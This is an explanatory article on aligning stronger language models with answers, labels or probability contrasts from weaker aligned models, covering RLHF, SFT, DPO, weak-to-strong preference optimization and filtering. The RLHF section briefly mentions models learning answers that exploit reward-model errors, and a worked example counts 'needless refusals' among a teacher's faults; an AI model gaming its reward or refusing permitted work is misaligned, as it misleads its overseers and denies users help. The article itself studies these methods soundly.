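# Training stronger language models on the outputs of aligned weaker ones instead of human feedback

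## What is the proposal, and what would it replace?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before developers release one as an assistant, they try to make it *aligned*, meaning that it behaves as they and its users intend. It should be helpful and honest, and it should not help anyone do serious harm. Developers usually train for this with human feedback, paying people to write and compare answers. Under the proposal, they would instead train the new model (the *strong student*) on answers from a less capable model that is already aligned (the *weak teacher*).

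### How human feedback aligns a model

Training starts with a *base model*, a network that has learned only to predict text. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has no settled habit of answering questions. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might produce an account of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the prompt as a random web page might. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 with human feedback, gave an answer that began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

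Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI got from the first kind of reply to the second. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers themselves. For the Moon prompt, that would mean a few sentences a child could follow. The researchers then ran *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), further training that raises the probability of the example answers. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT minimises

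$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts.

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, so the contractors next ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. A labeller might rank a plain account of the landing above one that digresses into orbital mechanics. Nine ranked answers give 36 *preference pairs*, each with two answers to one prompt and one marked as better. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so even careful human judgement is a noisy signal.

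The researchers used the pairs from some 33,000 prompts to fit a *reward model*, a separate model that gives an answer a score $r(x,y)$ meant to predict human approval. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes in this form:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

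The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B. If the plain Moon answer scores 2.0 and the orbital-mechanics answer 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the plain answer has an 82% chance of being preferred. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this, because the probability depends only on the gap. Training minimises the penalty $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. In the example, the penalty is about 0.2 if the labeller chose the plain answer and about 1.7 if the labeller chose the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

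The last stage gives *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) its name. The model writes an answer to the Moon prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In its basic form the quantity to maximise is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the model can learn answers that score well only because they exploit errors in the reward model. This stage used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

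Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, though both have 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A small aligned model can therefore behave better than a more capable base model a hundred times its size, and its outputs may be useful for training the larger model.

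### The proposal

The proposal keeps the SFT stage and its formula but trains on answers from an aligned weak model, the teacher. Developers collect a large set of prompts, sample an answer to each from the teacher, and fine-tune the strong student, which starts as a base model, on the results. For the Moon prompt, the small model's remark about people taking pictures goes into the training set, and SFT makes the large model more likely to produce it. Nobody writes new demonstrations or ranks answers, and developers don't train a separate reward model or run reinforcement learning against one.

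People still choose the prompts and check the finished model. Their earlier judgements also affect it indirectly, through the weaker model that teaches it. If contractors in 2022 rewarded that teacher for short, child-friendly explanations, the new model picks up the same preference from the teacher's outputs. Few published studies test the proposal by itself. Most also use some human labels, a reward model or a filter that discards bad answers, so a good result usually comes from a combination of methods.

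"Weaker" can mean smaller, older or lower-scoring on evaluations. These do not always coincide, since a recent small model can beat a large one from a few years before. The gap between teacher and student also varies widely. In one common academic pairing, a model with 3 billion parameters teaches one with 7 or 8 billion from a similar period, while OpenAI's 2023 experiments used models whose training computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. A teacher that is older rather than just smaller can also give stale answers, which reflect a policy on, say, medical questions that the developer has since changed.

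Writers often call such data "self-generated". The term can mean only that models wrote the answers, often models from the developer's own line, or more narrowly that a model learns from its own outputs. In *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), an example of the narrower sense, a model answers questions with a few worked examples in its prompt and trains on those answers, and the improved model then produces the next round of data. The teacher and the student are successive versions of one model, so they are the same size.

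### Why replace human feedback?

The most obvious motive is money. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgement costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. At those rates, 100,000 judgements would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. These prices are for judging answers, not writing them, but having a model write the answers also avoids paying people. Lambert also says that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, that deliveries are spread over perhaps six weeks, and that buyers often have to discard much of the early data.

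Human comparisons also seem to work best when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a close relative, so developers have to pay for new comparisons when they train a new model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic retrained their models roughly every week on new choices by crowdworkers, then had the same workforce compare answers from the new versions. This produced clearly better models. Example answers for SFT don't have this restriction, because developers train a base model on them directly, so one batch from a weak teacher could in principle be used to train several students.

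Synthetic preference data are cheap, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that they have little noise and a lot of bias, while human preference data are noisy but not very biased. The same reasoning should apply to sampled answers. Forty contractors make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but a single teacher model that is wrong about the Moon landing will repeat the error across thousands of answers, and sampling more answers won't correct it.

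A second motive is that human feedback works when people can tell good work from bad, and they may not be able to do so for emerging and future models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A labeller could not reliably tell whether the program does what the user asked or is safe to run. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) adds that human-produced data might limit a model's capability to the human level.

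The two motives place different requirements on the teacher. If the aim is to save money, the teacher need only write about as well as the people it replaces. The second problem is harder, because a weak model is no better placed than a person to judge work beyond its own ability. Replacing people with a weak model helps here only if the student ends up better than the outputs it was trained on. Burns and colleagues found that this can happen, though the degree varied a lot by task. Their small model was mainly a stand-in for future human supervisors, but they come close to the proposal when they note that aligning present models would become more convenient if GPT-3-level supervision were enough to align GPT-4.

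### From ALBA to weak-to-strong generalization

The idea that a modest aligned system could help produce a stronger one is older than chat assistants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, described it in a 2016 post called *ALBA: An explicit proposal for aligned AI*. In his proposal, a human overseer supplies the rewards that train a first agent. A step called amplification then turns that agent into a more capable overseer, for example by giving it much more time or combining many copies. The amplified agent trains the next one, and the cycle repeats.

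Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an undated page on a closely related scheme, gives the intuition that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one if it thinks for a long time. In its example, a person named Hugh rates the actions of an agent named Arthur, and may consult another copy of Arthur to do so. As Arthur improves, he and Hugh together become a better judge. Hugh only has to rate a sample of the actions, because a model fitted to those ratings can predict the rest.

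In both schemes, the overseer gets help before it supervises anything stronger. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) keeps that principle in Iterated Amplification, a method that builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. It uses no external reward function. The paper shows the method working on algorithmic tasks, which are very different from open-ended conversation.

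An early objection to ALBA also applies to this proposal. The post *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* granted that the scheme was good in practice but doubted that "aligned" has a meaning separate from capacity. A reward function might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people can think up. But a much more capable agent may bring about circumstances outside that range, where the function is not assured to match human happiness. A weak teacher's answers have the same limit, since they can show good conduct only in situations the teacher can handle.

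The work that began in 2023 dropped amplification. Burns and colleagues left the supervisor weak and tested how well a strong model could learn from its flawed labels. They expected some success because a large base model already knows a great deal. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user wanted, so the supervisor only needs to draw this knowledge out. Almost two years earlier, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had described InstructGPT in similar terms. It notes that the alignment stage used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, and suggests that this stage mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

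### Answers, labels and contrasts

Studies since then share the name "weak-to-strong", but their weak models supply quite different things.

Under the proposal, the teacher writes whole answers, such as the Moon explanation, and the student trains on them. *Limitations of refinement methods* lists this direct use of weak data among the main approaches, along with chains in which each model trains the next, and warns that direct use can degrade the strong model. Some results in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) look like a case of this. Its student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged 35.2 on the paper's alignment tests before the experiment. After plain fine-tuning on answers from a 3-billion-parameter teacher, it averaged 23.4, close to the teacher's 22.8. However, this student had already been through alignment training, so it had more to lose than the base model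 the proposal would train.

A weak model can instead supply *labels*. Given two Moon explanations, it marks the better one, and the answers may come from elsewhere. This replaces the contractors who compare answers and leaves the rest of preference training in place. Tao and Li (2024) studied this arrangement in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) adopts their set-up. People label a small part of the data (for example, 34,000 pairs or a fifth of a public Anthropic dataset), and a weak model trained on that part labels the rest. The experiments of Burns and colleagues also used labels, mostly right-or-wrong judgements on classification tasks. Tao and Li point out that these tasks are simpler than generating aligned answers, so the best-known evidence for weak teachers supports the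 proposal rather indirectly. Sharma, Keh and colleagues call the model that writes demonstrations the teacher and the model that judges answers the critic.

The third possibility is a *contrast* between two models. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) compare a weak model before and after alignment and train the strong model on the difference. Suppose alignment made the weak model twenty times more likely to give the plain Moon explanation and half as likely to give the one about relativity. Those ratios show how alignment changed the weak model, and the strong model can learn to change in the same way without copying the weak model's answers. The logarithm of such a ratio is an *implicit reward*, a score that requires no separately trained reward model.

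The proposal differs from ordinary *distillation*, which usually means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The mechanics can be identical, down to the SFT formula. Distillation is also very successful; according to Lambert, it now supplies better example answers than most human writers can produce at scale. This is good evidence that sampled text can carry behaviour from one model to another, but poor evidence that a strong student can outperform a weaker teacher. Distillation only aims for the student to match its teacher, and a strong student that merely matched a weak one would lose its advantage. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to go far beyond its supervision, like a class that receives third-grade supervision and produces twelfth-grade work.

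## How is a stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers?

After sampling the teacher's answers, developers can filter out bad ones before fine-tuning the student on the rest. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes generating training data as one of the simplest ways to use a weak model.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested a method close to the basic one on mathematics. The teacher, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote one worked solution to each problem in a training set. The researchers then fine-tuned the student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on all the solutions, right or wrong. Across five benchmarks, the teacher averaged 30.9%, while the student's average rose from 30.7% before fine-tuning to 45.6% after it. The experiment needed no human-written solutions and no reinforcement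 learning on the student, but the teacher had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning against known answers. The experiment also tested mathematical skill, which is easier to measure than good behaviour.

### Collecting prompts

The prompts determine which situations the weaker model's answers cover. Developers can collect prompts written by people (from forums, contests or chat logs), have a model write them, or have a model turn existing documents into questions.

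In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared dozens of sources of questions while holding the rest of the process fixed. For each source, they built 31,600 examples with answers from one teacher, then fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter student. Students trained on the best and worst sources of coding questions scored 17.2 points apart on average. Whether people or models had written the questions mattered little. The two best mathematics sets, one written by people and the other by models, gave nearly equal scores. Mixing sixteen coding sources instead of using the best two lowered scores by about 5 points. Using a small model to select harder questions, or those that drew long answers, raised scores by 4 to 6 points over random selection, but required a model call per question.

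The student there was smaller than its teachers, so this was ordinary distillation, and the tests covered only mathematics, code and science. An assistant handles a much wider range of requests, so a narrow set of prompts is probably riskier for alignment. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, makes the general point that alignment training can only work on behaviour that someone has sampled. For example, if no prompt asks for help making a poison, the training set will not include the teacher's polite refusal.

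### Sampling answers

Small teachers are cheap to sample from. Generating one token takes roughly $2P$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters, so for a fixed amount of computation

$$\frac{\text{answers from the weak model}}{\text{answers from the strong model}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}},$$

provided that their answers are about equally long. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, used this to compare two Gemma 2 models, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. The smaller model could write three solutions for every one from the larger. With three tries it solved 11% more of the problems at least once, although its solutions more often reached the right result through faulty reasoning.

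The researchers then discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model on the rest. On the smaller of two budgets, it did a relative 5.8% better when trained on the small model's solutions than on its own. When they drew just one solution per problem from each model, the large model's data were better. The small model's advantage came from producing more solutions, and it depended on having an answer key to filter out the wrong ones.

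Chat replies can't be checked against an answer key, so Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma models on unfiltered replies to 5,000 ordinary instructions. At August 2024 prices, one reply from Gemini 1.5 Pro cost as much as 35 from the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models trained on Flash's replies followed instructions more accurately than those trained on Pro's. This supports using cheap teachers but provides little evidence about weak ones, because Flash was a capable model teaching small open models.

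Developers also choose how randomly the teacher samples its answers. Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the teacher always writes its most probable next token, so one sample per prompt was enough. Random sampling gives several different answers to the same prompt. Guha and colleagues found that drawing sixteen answers per question was a good way to enlarge a dataset when good questions were scarce, though it took sixteen times as much computation for sampling. They also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though QwQ-32B scored lower itself.

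### Fine-tuning, and what the loss rewards

The SFT loss counts only the answer's tokens, so the student learns to reply to prompts and not to write them. Summed over those tokens, it is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. Write $\pi$ for the student and $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$ for the teacher. Averaged over the teacher's answers $y$ to a single prompt $x$, the loss splits into two parts:

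$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}_{\text{fixed by the teacher}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}}_{\text{gap between teacher and student}}.$$

Training can't change the first part of the loss. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) states the same result for SFT in general: the loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the training answers, including the bad ones.

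Suppose a teacher gives good answers 70% of the time, wrong answers 20% and needless refusals 10% (these numbers are invented). A student that imitates it perfectly has the same rates. If we treat each kind of answer as a single answer, this student's loss is about 0.80. A better-behaved student that gave 90% good answers, 5% wrong ones and 5% refusals would have a higher loss, about 0.97, so SFT would push it back towards the teacher's mistakes.

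The example assumes that developers sample answers with the probabilities the teacher assigns them. If the teacher usually answers each prompt correctly but sometimes gets it wrong, greedy decoding will tend to pick the good answer, so the training data will be better than the teacher's average answer. Greedy decoding won't help if the teacher consistently gets the same fifth of the prompts wrong.

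### Filtering

Filtering comes before fine-tuning and changes the distribution that the student imitates. If a filter keeps answer $y$ with probability $a(x,y)$, the new target is

$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(y \mid x) = \frac{a(x,y)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} a(x,y')\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y' \mid x)}.$$

In the illustration, a filter that removes half of the refusals leaves 95 of every 100 answers. About 74% of these are good, 21% are wrong and 5% are refusals. The share of wrong answers rises slightly because the filter removes none of them.

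A search for stock phrases will catch many refusals with very little effort. Catching wrong answers takes some knowledge of what is right. Answer keys are easy to use, but they exist mainly for mathematics and similar subjects. People can check answers to other questions, but this brings back much of the expense that the proposal is meant to avoid. A model can judge each answer with a single call, but it has its own biases. Song's survey mentions judges that favour longer answers, the first answer they see, or text from their own model family.

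Even so, a model judge can remove a lot of bad data. In the mathematics experiments of Bansal and colleagues, more than 65% of the unfiltered Gemma solutions ended in a wrong answer. Among the solutions that a model judge kept, about 25% did. The judge must therefore have rejected at least four in five of the wrong solutions, even if it kept every correct one.

How much this helps the student seems to depend on the teacher. Yuan and colleagues trained students on all the teacher's solutions, on the correct ones only, and on the incorrect ones only:

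| Teacher → student (parameters) | Teacher alone | Student before | All solutions | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B → 7B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 7B → 14B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 14B → 32B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

The students still learned a good deal from solutions with wrong final answers, presumably because many of the steps were sound. In the middle row, however, the student only matched its teacher when trained on unfiltered data, and surpassed it only when the researchers removed solutions with wrong final answers. Filtering mattered even more with a very weak teacher. Training on all the solutions from a half-billion-parameter model, which solved 32% of problems on one benchmark, lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 60% to 52%. Training on only the correct ones raised it to 69%.

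Guha and colleagues, by contrast, found no answer filter that clearly beat keeping every answer. On mathematics, keeping only the solutions that a GPT model verified gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for discarding half the solutions at random. A filter can throw out useful attempts at hard problems, and their teacher was far stronger than Yuan's, so it probably produced fewer bad solutions to remove. A weak teacher's answers are likely to need filtering more.

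### Two early variants

Developers trained models on model-written text before anyone called it weak-to-strong alignment. Two early methods show how much human material this kind of training can still use.

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the base model GPT-3 write its own instructions. The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 example tasks. They then repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two it had written earlier, and had it continue with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote the answers. The researchers used simple rules to remove near-duplicates, requests involving images and malformed examples, which left about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples.

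One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found only 54% valid in every respect. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. The score measures overlap with reference answers, and GPT-3 started so low partly because its answers rambled and ran on too long. Examples in roughly the right format could fix that even when their content was wrong.

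Self-Instruct still used human-written seed tasks and hand-made filters, but no human preference data. It trained a model on that model's own outputs, and the model was not aligned at the start. Alpaca, a well-known successor, came closer to the present proposal because human feedback influenced it indirectly, through another model's answers. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) reports that Alpaca used the Self-Instruct method for its prompts but took its answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had been through RLHF.

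In instruction backtranslation, a model writes the instructions rather than the answers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with about 500,000 passages from the web and had a model write an instruction that each passage might answer. A page about pruning roses, for instance, could become the answer to a gardening question. A seed model, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples, then rated each pair on a five-point scale. The researchers trained an improved model on the best pairs and used it to rate the candidates again.

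The strictest filter kept about 42,000 pairs. Adding more of the selected pairs steadily improved the student, while adding more unselected pairs did not. The final 65-billion-parameter model beat text-davinci-003 in 84% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. But people had written the seed examples and nearly all the text the student was trained to produce. Because the model wrote the questions and chose which pairs to keep, the experiment is better evidence for model-based filtering than for learning from a model's own answers.

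### Can imitation do more than imitate?

A common argument for RLHF is that SFT cannot correct the errors that build up when a model continues its own text, or make a model better than its data, whereas RLHF can in principle do both.

The first limit comes from *exposure bias*. During SFT, the student predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If the student starts an account of the Moon landing with the wrong year, a mistake the teacher never makes, it has no training example that shows how to recover, and its next sentence may build on the error. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes how an early error can make a student's text less and less like anything it saw in training.

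*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves that in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the answer's length. For example, a student that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers will write about 0.5 bad tokens on average in a 100-token answer, but about 48 in a 1,000-token answer. The longer answer gives it more chances to go wrong and more text left to write once it does.

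RLHF avoids this mismatch by having the student write complete answers during training and scoring them, including any mistakes. It can also overcome the second limit. People can recognise better answers than they can write, so a reward model trained on their choices can give high scores to answers better than any in the dataset. This depends on the reward model staying accurate on unfamiliar answers and on the demonstrations leaving room for improvement.

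Exposure bias may be less harmful than the worst case suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, need not get worse as answers get longer. This result assumes that the student can represent the teacher's behaviour and that the total reward for an answer stays within a fixed range. The guarantees are weaker when the teacher samples at random, as language models usually do, but small tests on text generation broadly agreed with the theory.

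According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the makers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all include a training stage in which the student writes the text and a teacher gives feedback on each token. This may work poorly with a weak teacher. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) warns that a teacher's guidance can become unreliable on text unlike its own, and a stronger student could easily write such text.

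In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under idealised conditions, RLHF, which fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning, leads to the same result as training directly on the same preference data. A reward model can't contain more information than the data behind it. The best explanation they found for RLHF's advantage in practice is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, so a good reward model is easier to learn. Plain SFT on a weak teacher's answers lacks this advantage because the data contain no comparisons from which to learn a reward model.

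Direct comparisons of fine-tuning on a model's answers with reinforcement learning give mixed results. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), fine-tuning on answers from a 120-billion-parameter model lowered the student's score on a mathematics benchmark from 87.6 to 83.6, while reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter judge raised it to 89.6. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found nearly the opposite. In their pilot, 1,200 correct demonstrations raised accuracy on hard problems from 31% to 79%. In the full study, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning brought no detectable improvement on familiar problems and an improvement of a third of a point on unfamiliar ones. Unlike those demonstrations, however, a weak teacher's answers may include errors.

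The results of Yuan and colleagues are therefore hard to explain from the loss alone. A student that perfectly imitated their 1.5-billion-parameter teacher should have scored about 31%, but their student scored 46% without any filtering to improve the data. Its imitation must have been imperfect in a way that raised its score.

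## Can a weaker model show what is better and worse without a reward model?

A stronger model trained only to copy a weaker model's answers gets no signal about which ones are good. Developers can provide that signal by comparing two answers to the same prompt, or the weaker model before and after its alignment, and training the stronger model on the difference. This doesn't require a separate reward model, and the stronger model doesn't have to end up resembling the weaker one.

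### Direct preference optimization

Most of these methods use or adapt *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler way to learn from human preference pairs. The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without drifting far from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. Averaged over the answers that the model $\pi$ writes to a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise equals

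$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r),\qquad \pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi_r$ add up to one. Training can't change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best possible model: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

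$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up over every possible answer, which nobody can do. But only the gap between two rewards matters in the Bradley-Terry model, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models, in place of the reward in the loss for training a reward model. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, this gives the DPO loss:

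$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward. Training starts with $\pi$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The researchers found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

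DPO removes the reward model and reinforcement learning, but it still needs someone to mark the better answer. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, using human preferences where they had them, and found that it matched or beat RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### Reading preferences off a weak model

The same algebra works on a model that somebody else has already aligned. Suppose an aligned weak model gives answer A a probability of 0.02, while its unaligned version gave it 0.005. For answer B the figures are 0.01 after alignment and 0.02 before. The log-ratios are

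$$\log\frac{0.02}{0.005}=1.39,\qquad \log\frac{0.01}{0.02}=-0.69.$$

With $\beta = 1$ the gap is 2.08, and $\sigma(2.08)$ is 0.89, so the pair of models implies an 89% preference for A. The aligned model is only twice as likely to write A as B, but the unaligned model was four times as likely to write B as A, so the implied odds are eight to one in favor of A. Dividing by the unaligned model's probabilities removes tendencies the weak model had before alignment and keeps what alignment changed. Changing $\beta$ affects only the strength of the preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same numbers imply a 55% preference for A.

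Zhu and colleagues use this score to train a stronger model in Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization (WSPO). If the strong model should earn the weak pair's implicit reward without drifting too far from its own starting point, its ideal probabilities are

$$\pi^{\text{strong}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^{\text{strong}}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{aligned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

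To approach this target, they minimise a squared difference, averaged over a set of prompts and answers and divided by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi^{\text{strong}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{strong}}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{aligned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the strong model should make the same relative change as the weak one, so answer A becomes four times as likely and answer B half as likely. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the factors are 16 and one quarter. The main experiments used $\gamma = 0.1$, which raises the ratios to the tenth power and turns a factor of four into about a million. The loss also omits the constant that would make the target probabilities add up to one, on the assumption that this constant should stay close to one. That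 seems doubtful when $\gamma$ is so small, so the formula for the ideal model is at best a rough guide to what training produces.

To train the strong model, WSPO needs only prompts with one answer each, not preference pairs. It uses the answers only to measure how alignment changed the weak model, so they don't have to be good. When Zhu and colleagues trained on the rejected answers from a preference dataset, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard still rose from 34.4 to 40.3, compared with 45.2 when they used the chosen answers. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins.

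The labels enter earlier, when DPO aligns the weak model. For their largest experiment, the researchers used about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose labels come from an AI judge. As a baseline, they ran DPO on the strong model with the same pairs. These are the Arena-Hard scores with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Strong student | Its weak model, before → after DPO | Student before | Student after DPO | Student after WSPO |
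|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, base model after SFT | 0.9 → 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 2.4 → 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.6 → 11.2 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |

The weak models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Judges' bias towards long answers doesn't seem to explain the gains, because Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length-corrected score on another test, AlpacaEval 2, also rose from 30.7 to 47.0. The model's average over five tests of knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics rose by about a point.

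These results are strong but puzzling. The small Llama model got slightly worse at Arena-Hard during its own alignment, yet the change in its probabilities raised the large model's score by 9 points. Exaggerating the change accounts for some of the effect. When the researchers used the 7-billion-parameter base model's own DPO run as the signal, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the model scored 10.9 at $\gamma = 1$, about the same as DPO's 11.2, and 15.3 at $\gamma = 0.1$. But the signal from the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the same model's score to 27.7. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain why the strong model amplifies the signal.

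Another of their tests is closer to the proposal because the student starts as a base model. They applied the difference between the base and instruct versions of the small Qwen model directly to a stronger base model, and the stronger model's score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3. WSPO seems to work best on a student that can already answer questions, so developers would probably still need SFT first. They also did not consider safety or honesty when designing the method.

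Developers can also use an implicit reward without training the strong model. Two earlier methods, proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning, take the difference between a small model's token scores before and after alignment and add it to a large language model's scores as it writes. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, do something similar for image and video generators. At each generation step, they run the unaligned and aligned versions of a small model and add the difference between their outputs to the large model's output. The large model's weights stay fixed, and a single number sets the strength of the effect. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the large model improved on every reward they measured and sometimes exceeded the small aligned model. However, the method requires two extra runs of the small model at every step.

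### Pairs in which both answers are weak

WSPO requires a weak model's probabilities before and after alignment, but a simpler method needs only text. If a larger model usually writes better answers than a smaller one, developers can sample one answer from each and mark the larger model's as better without reading either.

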